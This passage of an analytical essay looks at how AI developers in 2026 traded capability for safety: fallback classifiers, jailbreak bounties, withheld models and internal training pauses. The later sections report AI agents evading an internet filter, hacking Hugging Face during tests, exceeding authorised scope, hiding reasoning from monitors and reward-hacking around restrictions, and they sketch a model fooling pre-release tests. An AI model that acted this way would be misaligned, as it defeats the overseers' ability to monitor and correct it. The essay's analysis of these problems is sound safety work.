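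| GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | 5 months |

These pairs show that a customer who was satisfied with the best model of early 2026 could get the same general capability from OpenAI's cheapest model by July. They don't show that smaller models are catching up faster than before, because the pairs come from different companies and price ranges.

Openly available models have also become more capable for their size. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) analysed benchmark results for more than 5,000 of them and found that the size a model needed to average 35% across six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that developers may have tuned models to do well on these tests without making them as useful as their scores suggest.

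When a small model improves, a developer that chose it because it was too weak to do harm gains capability but loses some of that safety. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol was still far behind GPT-6 Astra at writing software attacks. Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the top level of risk in OpenAI's own safety framework. Two months later, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

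The two models may not be equally dangerous despite sharing a rating, because each level covers a range of ability. InfoCity also names only Astra as reaching High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, so Sol may still be the safer choice for some purposes. But a developer could no longer treat Sol as too weak for serious cyberattacks, so OpenAI tightened its filters and monitoring.

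Simpler harms may need very little capability. Puri simulated the computing power needed for disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, assuming models with under 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for all of them. He concedes that models of this size have not been fully proven capable of carrying out the campaigns. Still, choosing a slightly weaker model is unlikely to help much against fraud that a far smaller one may already make possible.

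A developer can respond to this improvement by repeatedly replacing its weaker model so that it always stays 5.3 points behind the best on Epoch AI's index. Based on the index's trend, the weaker model would then reach any given level of general capability roughly 4.5 months after the best one. If a dangerous skill comes with that level, the protection also lasts only about 4.5 months.

The developer could instead keep the same old model. Its measured abilities would stay roughly the same, apart from gains as people find better ways to use it, but its gap to the best model would grow. At 14 points a year, a gap of 5.3 points becomes 19.3 after one year, or about 16.5 months of progress. With horizons doubling every four months, the old model would complete tasks about a seventeenth as long as the best model could. Few customers with demanding work would accept that, although someone who uses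 the model to summarise meetings might not care.

A third possibility is that a new model improves more at useful work than at the dangerous task. Opus 5 partly did this in biology but not in cybersecurity, so developers can't assume that a new model will.

### Benefits that benchmarks miss

Benchmark scores do not measure the work that a stronger model would have done for other people. Defensive security is the clearest example. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, had already been using the model to find and fix bugs.

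That leaves a rise of about 1,000 flaws a month over the old record. If stronger models caused the whole rise, keeping them from defenders would have left roughly that many more flaws undisclosed for each month of delay. This is probably an overestimate, because the timing alone doesn't prove the cause and other models were also finding flaws. Disclosed flaws also still have to be repaired, and attackers can read the disclosures.

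The disclosures also show that a developer can withhold a model from the public and still keep some of its benefit. In this case, organisations outside Project Glasswing went without the model and had to look for flaws with weaker tools or wait for others to publish them. Those left out might include a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software.

There is no comparable count of work lost in safety research. A researcher who needs help with code or routine experiments may lose little by using a slightly older model, as with other everyday work. Harder research, such as checking a long argument for a hidden mistake, might suffer more. Leike's view that alignment research can bear a very high tax applies only to tasks that the weaker model can eventually finish.

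Studying a weaker model is also a poor substitute for studying the stronger one. For example, a researcher limited to Anthropic's less capable models might have underestimated the motivated reasoning that AISI found in Mythos 5. A developer can avoid most of this loss by using the weaker model for its ordinary work and letting researchers test the stronger one in a closed environment, though these tests would still miss faults that appear only in everyday use.

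How much people lose by waiting also depends on what they are waiting for. A proof of an Erdős problem is worth nearly as much four months later, but an attacker can use an unrepaired flaw in the meantime, and a patient may die before a delayed treatment arrives. Two choices with the same delay on Epoch AI's index can therefore cause very different losses, and a developer can't compare them without knowing what its users would have done with the stronger model.

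## How does sending risky requests to a weaker model work?

Passing risky requests to a weaker model can reduce misuse with little loss of capability on average, but a few users bear most of that loss. It also does little to protect anyone if the strong model itself misbehaves.

### From the request to the answer

Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model and differ only in the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside it. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and building frontier AI systems. They also screen for distillation, which is collecting a model's answers to train a competing model.

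The system card for the two models (Anthropic, 2026) describes what happens when a classifier flags a request. In Anthropic's own apps, the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming that model. When the request comes from a company that has built Claude into its own software through the main programming interface, Anthropic by default blocks it and sends back the reason. The company can write code that tries another model or turn on automatic fallback. Otherwise, its users get a refusal.

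Fallback supplements an older safeguard. Anthropic already used classifiers to block a narrow range of requests about biological and chemical weapons outright, and it kept those classifiers on Fable 5.

Checking every request with a large model would be slow and expensive. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes how Anthropic checks requests in two stages for Claude Opus 5, which has its own fallback for cybersecurity. A simple classifier called a probe checks every request by reading the model's activations. It passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges both the input and the answer. The checks cover everything Opus 5 reads, including files, search results and connected tools, so an innocent question could trigger fallback if the user attached a file of attack code.

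### What Fable 5 hands over

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers cover writing attacks on software flaws and other offensive work, such as scouting a network and moving through it. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 found software flaws and turned them into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 with flagged requests blocked instead of passed to Opus, the model made no progress on offensive tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to get around the classifiers.

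Anthropic went much further than before in biology and chemistry, sending most requests to Opus 4.8. It worried that well-resourced groups might use the stronger model for dangerous research, and that models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. A gene therapist and someone designing a dangerous virus might ask for the same prediction, and a classifier that sees only the request can't reliably tell them apart.

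Anthropic addresses this problem by checking the user as well as the request. Vetted cyber defenders can use Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version of Fable 5 for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. Each group then gets the strong model's help in its own field but not in the other.

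### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on its answers to requests about building frontier AI, instead of a fallback to a weaker model. Anthropic weakened these answers by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or adding a small set of specially trained parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

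If those organisations accounted for all of the affected traffic and each sent as many requests as the average customer, Anthropic would have weakened at least 30% of their answers (0.03/0.1). The real share was probably lower, because companies that build AI models presumably use Claude more than most customers do.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but that rule would not stop developers willing to break it. Mint reports that the company also cited national security, saying it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in AI models and chips.

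Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. An engineer who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer might wrongly blame the idea being tested, or build on faulty code. Researchers comparing models would also underrate Fable 5 without knowing why. The limits made it harder for rivals to use Claude to improve their own systems, so outsiders had reason to ask whether the limits protected the public, Anthropic's business, or both.

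Secrecy has one security advantage, because people trying to evade a classifier don't learn when it has flagged a request and so don't know to rephrase it and try again. But Anthropic used visible fallbacks in cybersecurity and biology, where a successful evasion might do more immediate harm, so it is hard to see why AI research needed hidden limits.

Two days after launch, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong trade-off" and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. According to the revised system card, the classifiers target work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that pretrain large models, and should not affect most AI research. The change addressed objections to the secrecy, but not to the restriction itself. Another Mint article describes a growing debate over who should control access to dangerous AI capabilities.

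### OpenAI's earlier version

OpenAI used fallback four months before Fable 5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced a programming model in February and warned that some requests with elevated cyber risk might go to GPT-5.2 instead. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the new model could automate an entire cyberattack, and called the safeguards a precaution.

It is unclear how many users this affected. In *Cyber Safety*, its guide to the safeguard, OpenAI gives no count and says only that it expects the fallback to affect "a very small portion of traffic". At first, some users got no notice. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer wrote on a programmers' forum that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different. The customer's logs from 12 February showed that GPT-5.2 was answering. The customer later reported that the switch had happened again, even after an identity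 check that was supposed to restore access.

OpenAI soon began adding notices, starting with a test version of its command-line tool. It had been more open than Anthropic was about Fable 5's hidden limits, because it named the fallback model in its announcement and anyone who checked the logs could see which model had answered. But a programmer who hadn't read the announcement or checked the logs could have worked with a weaker model for a day without knowing it.

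Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that repeated flags could also send all of a user's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user passed the identity check or OpenAI lifted the restriction. OpenAI planned to switch to judging requests individually in most cases. For companies that use its models in their own software, OpenAI may instead cut off access to the model and return an error. If the company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one suspicious user can cause the whole organisation to lose access.

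OpenAI published benchmark scores for both models, which give an idea of what users lost and how much protection the switch provided:

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 56.8% | 55.6% | 98% |
| Cybersecurity contest problems | 77.6% | 67.7% | 87% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 77.3% | 62.2% | 80% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 64.7% | 37.9% | 59% |

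A good fallback model is much worse than the stronger model at the dangerous task and nearly as good at everything else. GPT-5.2 was not an ideal fallback, because it kept more of the stronger model's score on cybersecurity problems than on ordinary computer use. Opus 4.8, by comparison, kept only about a tenth of the new model's success at writing attacks. However, contest problems are a weak measure of real attacks, and Vaughan says GPT-5.2 refused more security requests, so the switch may have protected people better than the scores suggest.

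OpenAI has since also developed separate models for trusted security professionals. In April 2026 it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a more capable model in November, trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Vetted defenders are therefore less likely to lose access to a capable model when their work resembles an attack.

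### The average cost and who bears it

If the cost of fallback is the quality that users lose, a simple formula gives the average:

average loss = share of requests downgraded × gap between the models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer downgrades 5% of requests and that the weaker model's answers are 20% less useful. Average usefulness falls by 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. For a biologist who has 60% of requests downgraded, it falls by 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%.

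Real figures don't match the formula's inputs exactly. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% is a share of sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If the classifiers flag one of 20 requests in each affected session, the share of requests downgraded is much lower than the share of sessions affected.

The loss also depends on the capability gap on the flagged requests, which may be larger than the average gap. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. This preference rate can't be converted into a percentage of usefulness, but it suggests that biologists lost more per request than Fable 5's four-point lead on a general index implies. If the gap for the biologist in the example were 50%, the loss would rise to 30%.

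Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted because a flag at any step can trigger fallback. If each of a task's 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of triggering fallback, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of mostly ordinary technical work. That is over four times the maximum share of sessions implied by Anthropic's figure, though the benchmark may contain more security tasks than most users' work does.

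### Concentrating the safety tax

A safety tax puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage to its rivals if it pays the tax on every action. If it pays only on the few actions that could lead to a catastrophe, even a very expensive measure adds little to the total. Suppose 0.1% of actions are that risky and the developer spends 100 times as much on each of them. Relative to an ordinary budget of 1, the total is

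0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099,

an increase of about 10%. The money could pay for several models to check each action, or for a small model that reasons at great length so that a monitor can follow its work.

Some risky actions are easy to recognise. For example, a change to the training of a company's next AI model clearly deserves more care than a change to a web page. A developer can also arrange its work so that only a few actions are dangerous, much as a company gives only a few employees access to its bank account and has everyone else send requests to those employees.

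The main difficulty is that risky actions may not be easy to single out. Because they are so rare, even a fairly accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless ones. In an invented example, a developer handles a million actions, of which 1,000 are risky. Its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
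| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

About 92% of the flagged actions are harmless. If each flagged action costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the total cost rises by about 108% rather than 10%, and 100 risky actions still get no extra protection. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the increase to about 19%. The argument therefore depends on a very precise classifier, or on designing the work so that the developer knows in advance which actions are risky.

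The risky actions may also be longer than average. If 0.1% of actions used 1% of all computation, using 100 times as much on them would roughly double total computation, even with a perfect classifier. Some harms have no single risky step because the danger comes from combining many ordinary steps.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker, cheaper model avoids extra computing costs, and a false alarm may even save money. But users get worse answers, and the developer can easily underestimate this drop in quality because it doesn't appear on its computing bill.

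### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Vaughan lists ordinary work that set off OpenAI's classifier, including login code, network protocols and security tests. One user reported a flag during routine work on a program's interface. These reports don't give an error rate, since people rarely report requests that weren't flagged, but they do suggest which kinds of work are most likely to be flagged. Vaughan warns that without special access, security teams would trigger the fallback so consistently that the tool would be useless for their audits.

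In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to Opus "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought Fable 5 was very obviously the best model. Anthropic later set looser limits on Opus 5, which falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests and can scan source code for flaws without triggering a fallback.

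Special access helps people the developer is willing to vet. An independent researcher or a student may find it harder to qualify than an employee of a large security company, and could have to use the weaker model for the same work.

### Harmful requests that get through

A classifier also misses some dangerous requests, especially when people try to fool it. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks, and participants found no universal one in over 1,000 hours of testing. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. OpenAI's earlier safeguards seem to have been easier to break, though the tests differed too much for a direct comparison. Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in an OpenAI contest, and that AISI found one in ten hours of work.

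Sherwood News reports that US officials also raised national security concerns about Fable 5's safeguards and gave Anthropic verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic played down the jailbreak's significance and said the technique could also affect other models, such as GPT-5.5. The company suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but later restored it.

Even a small error rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who tried 100 wordings would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic acknowledges that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone can use them on a large scale. It therefore keeps data from business customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days to look for attacks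 spread over many requests that each seem harmless.

The fallback model's own ability limits how much the classifier can achieve. Let c be the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and r the weaker model's success at the harmful task as a fraction of the stronger model's. The harmful help that remains, as a fraction of what the strong model would give without safeguards, is

(1 − c) + c × r.

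If a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests (a figure invented for this example) and the fallback is Opus 4.8, with r at about 0.10, roughly 11% of the harmful help remains. Nine tenths of that comes from Opus, and the rest comes from requests the classifier missed. If the fallback is GPT-5.2, with r at 0.87, about 87% remains. Benchmark ratios are only a rough stand-in for real harm, and both fallback models can refuse. But the calculation suggests that a developer with a good classifier may gain more from choosing a weaker fallback than from improving the classifier.

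Sending risky requests to a weaker model doesn't help if someone steals the stronger one, because the thief could run it without any classifiers. Anthropic warned in the system card that a sophisticated state-backed group making a determined attempt might well get access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing its parameters. Anthropic did not think that such groups were making this a priority.

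### When the model's own conduct is the danger

Fallback classifiers look mainly for dangerous subjects and signs of bad intent from the user. They may miss a model that deletes a customer's records during routine database work or quietly does a poor job. The request was harmless, so the strong model keeps working on it.

Releasing Fable 5 to the public increased this kind of exposure. In its system card, Anthropic listed two more ways a misaligned model might do harm once in general use. It might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic considered the overall risk very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected organisations. The classifier for frontier AI work might keep Fable 5 out of some of the most sensitive research, but a government official asking for policy advice would still get Fable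 5.

Even if a classifier did switch models, Opus 4.8 would probably not misbehave less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic's automated pre-release tests found about the same low level of misaligned behaviour in both models.

A classifier that also reads the model's output could catch some of this behaviour by accident. For example, a cybersecurity classifier might flag a model that started breaking into a server during an ordinary programming job. The AISI tests in which Mythos 5 acted against real people can't show how often this would work, because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. To catch misbehaviour reliably, a developer would need a monitor that compares each action with what the user asked for, whatever the subject.

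## When have developers held back their strongest model?

A developer that doesn't trust its classifiers, or that worries about how the strong model itself might behave, can withhold the model from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, but in the four best-known cases the public got the withheld model or a comparable one within nine months. The company could usually keep using the model in the meantime.

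### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company worried that people would use it for fake news articles, impersonation and spam, so at first it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. In November it released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

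That outcome is hard to interpret. The staged release may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to need one. OpenAI also had little control over the technology. Two recent Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

The delay mainly hurt outside researchers, who could not test the full GPT-2 model for almost nine months. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI sold no language model at the time, so it gave up little revenue by waiting, and its warning attracted attention, but neither fact is enough to establish what its staff believed.

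One reason for caution in 2019 was that OpenAI published GPT-2's parameters for anyone to download, so it could never take a release back. This applies less to today's leading models, because OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on computers they control. They can add a classifier or withdraw access, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5. An early release is therefore less risky, provided nobody steals the parameters, although withdrawing a model can't undo an attack that has already happened.

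### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to the AI Futures Notes blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. In April it announced the model and gave it only to selected organisations, while everyone else kept using weaker Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences.

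Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software engineer critical of Anthropic, notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction. One group with access is still a much smaller risk than millions of users.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public on 9 June, with fallback for risky requests. It had started using Mythos itself 15 weeks earlier. Tech Trenches quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He is well placed to judge, but he also has an interest in making the loss look large, and a lead in months doesn't measure lost sales.

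A limited release also needs fewer chips than a public one, and a model gets a lot of press when its maker calls it too dangerous for the public. The release of Fable 5 somewhat supports the safety explanation, because Anthropic opened the model class to the public once it had classifiers it considered good enough. But Anthropic may also have added chips during those months. Outsiders don't know how much spare capacity it had that spring, so they can't rule out that a shortage of chips was part of the reason for the limited release.

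Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 depended heavily on those classifiers. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic had judged the same model too great a cyber risk to release to the public without safeguards. The US government then put export controls on Fable 5 and also restricted the public release of GPT-5.6, according to AI Futures Notes. Customers had to wait in those cases too, but the developers had not chosen the delay.

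### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A source cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) traced a broader change of thinking at AI companies to July, when OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capability outpaced its work on safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

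Customers kept using GPT-5.6 Sol in the meantime, but only for about four weeks. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The release began on 3 September.

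Most users therefore got the strong model with one kind of ability restricted, rather than a weaker model. This reduces misuse with little effect on people who don't work in security. It does much less to reduce the risk that the model itself misbehaves.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, halting its rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

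Customers still had GPT-6 Astra and also got GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI introduced at its DevDay event. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* describes Sol as the only model to get the 6.1 upgrade. This is the plainest 2026 example of choosing a less capable model for safety, because OpenAI had a stronger and a weaker model in the same generation and released only the weaker one.

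Most customers probably lost little, because GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on coding and computer use. The loss for the hardest projects is unknown, because outsiders never got to test GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither cost nor publicity is a convincing alternative explanation for holding it back. OpenAI had already paid to train the model and had planned its launch, and a newspaper report of failed safety tests was bad publicity.

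Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI claimed that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Its price per token was 20% lower, according to Webtekno. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had needed more time to bring GPT-6.1 Astra into line with its internal safety standards, according to Inc. Russia.

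GPT-6.2 Astra was still at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the case for releasing it depended on better behaviour and stronger safeguards rather than less dangerous abilities. OpenAI's own tests aren't enough on their own to establish those improvements. Its results on whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within scope had conflicted with AISI's.

### Use inside the companies

A company's staff and agents use a new model before any customer does, often with access to code and computers that customers never see. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which did noticeably better on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent work and data generation.

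Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which it described as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates as part of ordinary research. It didn't claim to be holding the model back for safety, so a gap between a company's internal and public models is not always evidence of caution.

Both companies have also limited their own use. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a long-horizon model, which can work on a task for a long time without help. In August, according to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

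The broadest pause came in September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and lets staff stop them quickly.

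Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, following two incidents reported in late July. One involved Mythos 5, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job.

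Outsiders learned of the training pause only at the end of August. Two weeks before, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The two statements may have been about different kinds of work, but nobody could have inferred the training pause from the earlier one.

In November Anthropic announced that it would temporarily use older models for some of its own research. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei called the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

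A rough calculation shows how little 14 days is likely to cost. If capabilities research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the one before it, the rule loses

14 × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model speeds up research by 25% (an invented figure), the loss is 2.8 days. Even if it doubles the speed, the loss is a week. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. One new model is therefore unlikely to double the speed by itself.

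The benefit may be small too. Two weeks gives testers some time to find faults before the model can influence its successor, but Anthropic's much longer pre-release audits have missed serious faults. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei names nobody to check compliance. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organisations employee-like access, and they might be able to check if the company shared a log of which projects used the model.

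### Postponing the next model

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and make their parameters harder to steal. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur.

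Postponing a training run is different from choosing a less capable model, though some news coverage confused the two. When Anthropic postponed its run, it had not yet trained a stronger model to hold back, and its customers kept access to everything already on sale. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a pause in releasing the latest model, but it also quotes Amodei on two separate decisions that do count as choosing a less capable model. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and it had limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

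| Anthropic's decision | Does the stronger model exist? | Who uses a weaker model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pretraining in January instead of November | No | Nobody, until the delayed model would have been ready |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models | Yes | Customers |
| Limiting internal use of a frontier model | Yes | Some of Anthropic's staff |
| 14-day rule | Yes | Staff doing capabilities research |

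Scripps News reports that Anthropic had continued to update Mythos and Fable in recent months, so the pause in general release did not leave customers with an ageing product.

A delayed training run can still lower the capability available later. If it delays the release by the full six weeks, customers will be about 1.6 points behind where they would have been on Epoch AI's index, based on progress of 14 points a year. That is under a third of the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

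Safety and publicity are hard to separate in this case. Anthropic published the essay 11 days after its shares began trading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also facing mounting criticism from AI safety researchers. It therefore had reasons to publicize the delay, whatever its reason for delaying. The share price closed 15.9% higher on the day the essay was published, but this isn't good evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

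The delay is probably genuine. Anthropic had already disclosed it as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the company would be unlikely to invent it in a document where false statements carry legal penalties. The blog's better point is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check whether the run would have been ready to start in November.

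### Employees who doubt that release can be safe

On 24 November, Axios published Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), an account of the debate inside the two companies based on more than two dozen sources. Mills wrote in the opening lines that many employees no longer believed the companies' powerful internal models could be safely released (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release*, 2026).

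The story spread quickly, but other outlets repeated Mills's reporting without independently confirming it. The sources are unnamed, and "familiar with the internal debates" could include people who don't work at either company. Mills's two dozen sources also can't show how common the view is, because Anthropic alone has recruited thousands of people, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones.

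According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some sources thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and the debate also covered keeping future models for internal use only. Business Today's *Stop training new models* mentions a compromise in which companies would offer the models' abilities through business, scientific and mathematical products instead of releasing the models in full. That would resemble the limited release of Mythos Preview, except that it might be permanent.

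The employees gave two main reasons for concern: reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn rewards by getting around safety restrictions, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people who check it. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes one researcher's warning that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". The concern about hidden reasoning fits what OpenAI has published about Astra, whose reasoning often left out what monitors needed. This makes the employees' worries more credible, but it doesn't rule out a future method that could make such models safe to release.

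Neither company contradicted the main claim in its reply. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so had downsides, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### Does holding a model back leave the danger inside?

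AI Futures Notes uses that last point to argue against delaying public release. If a company uses a new model internally to help build a more capable successor, the new model could pass on harmful goals that nobody noticed. By the time a model capable of seizing power is ready for release, it may be able to fool the tests or persuade people to deploy it, so the safety check should come earlier, before the company lets a model do its research.

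Delaying a release also widens the gap between the company's best model and the models everyone else can see. Outside researchers then study weaker models, while voters and officials underestimate what AI can do. A few people inside the company gain an advantage over everyone outside it, even if the model has no faults. According to the post, sharing the model with selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, loses most of the benefits of a public release.

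The incidents of 2026 support the claim that much of the danger is internal. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models all happened during tests, so delaying public release would not have prevented them, though a stricter test environment might have.

There is also some evidence for the larger public jump. When Fable 5 came out, it was about four months of progress ahead of Opus 4.8. People could probably adapt to a jump of that size. If Anthropic had held its best model back for a year, its customers might have moved at once to a model that could handle tasks about eight times as long.

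The main reply is that delay gives people time to build defences. This argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where a defender with early access can use the strong model to find and fix a flaw before attackers have a model as good. The record number of flaws that organisations disclosed in June is some evidence that Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview in this way.

A few months of warning helps defenders less in biology, because nobody can patch the human body's weaknesses like software. AI Futures Notes acknowledges that attackers probably have a greater advantage there. But it expects refusals to hamper defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, so a developer could release the model and block dangerous requests. Blocking can still hinder scientists, as it did with Fable 5's first biology classifiers.

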